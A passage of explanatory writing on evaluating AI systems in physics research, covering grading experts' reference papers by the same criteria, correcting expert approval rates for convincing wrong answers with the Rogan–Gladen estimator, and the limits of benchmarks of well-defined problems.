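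Grading the experts' own work by the same rules also helps. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) grades reference papers and reports supplied by the people who wrote its research tasks. Most earned full marks, but one published paper earned only 50%, and two other references failed a mandatory requirement. A paper may lose marks because it wasn't written for the task, but a system that loses marks on the same criteria isn't necessarily worse than the experts.

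Expert approval is weak evidence if wrong answers are convincing. If experts accept 95% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, they will approve 90% of the answers from a system that is right 80% of the time, and 85% from one that is right only 60% of the time. To measure how easily experts are misled, an evaluator can mix in questions whose answers are known from a slower or more expensive method that the experts can't use. The Rogan–Gladen estimator can then correct the approval rate, provided the experts make mistakes at the same rates on the other questions.

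Evaluators may also have to assume that a system that is accurate on checkable questions is accurate on the rest, which can be a big assumption. Chandra and colleagues found that Astra could do almost all of their calculations, but noted in October 2026 that autonomous agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Ansari and colleagues tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in the field and could not fully solve any of them. In both cases the harder work included choosing what to calculate, which a benchmark of well-defined problems does not test.
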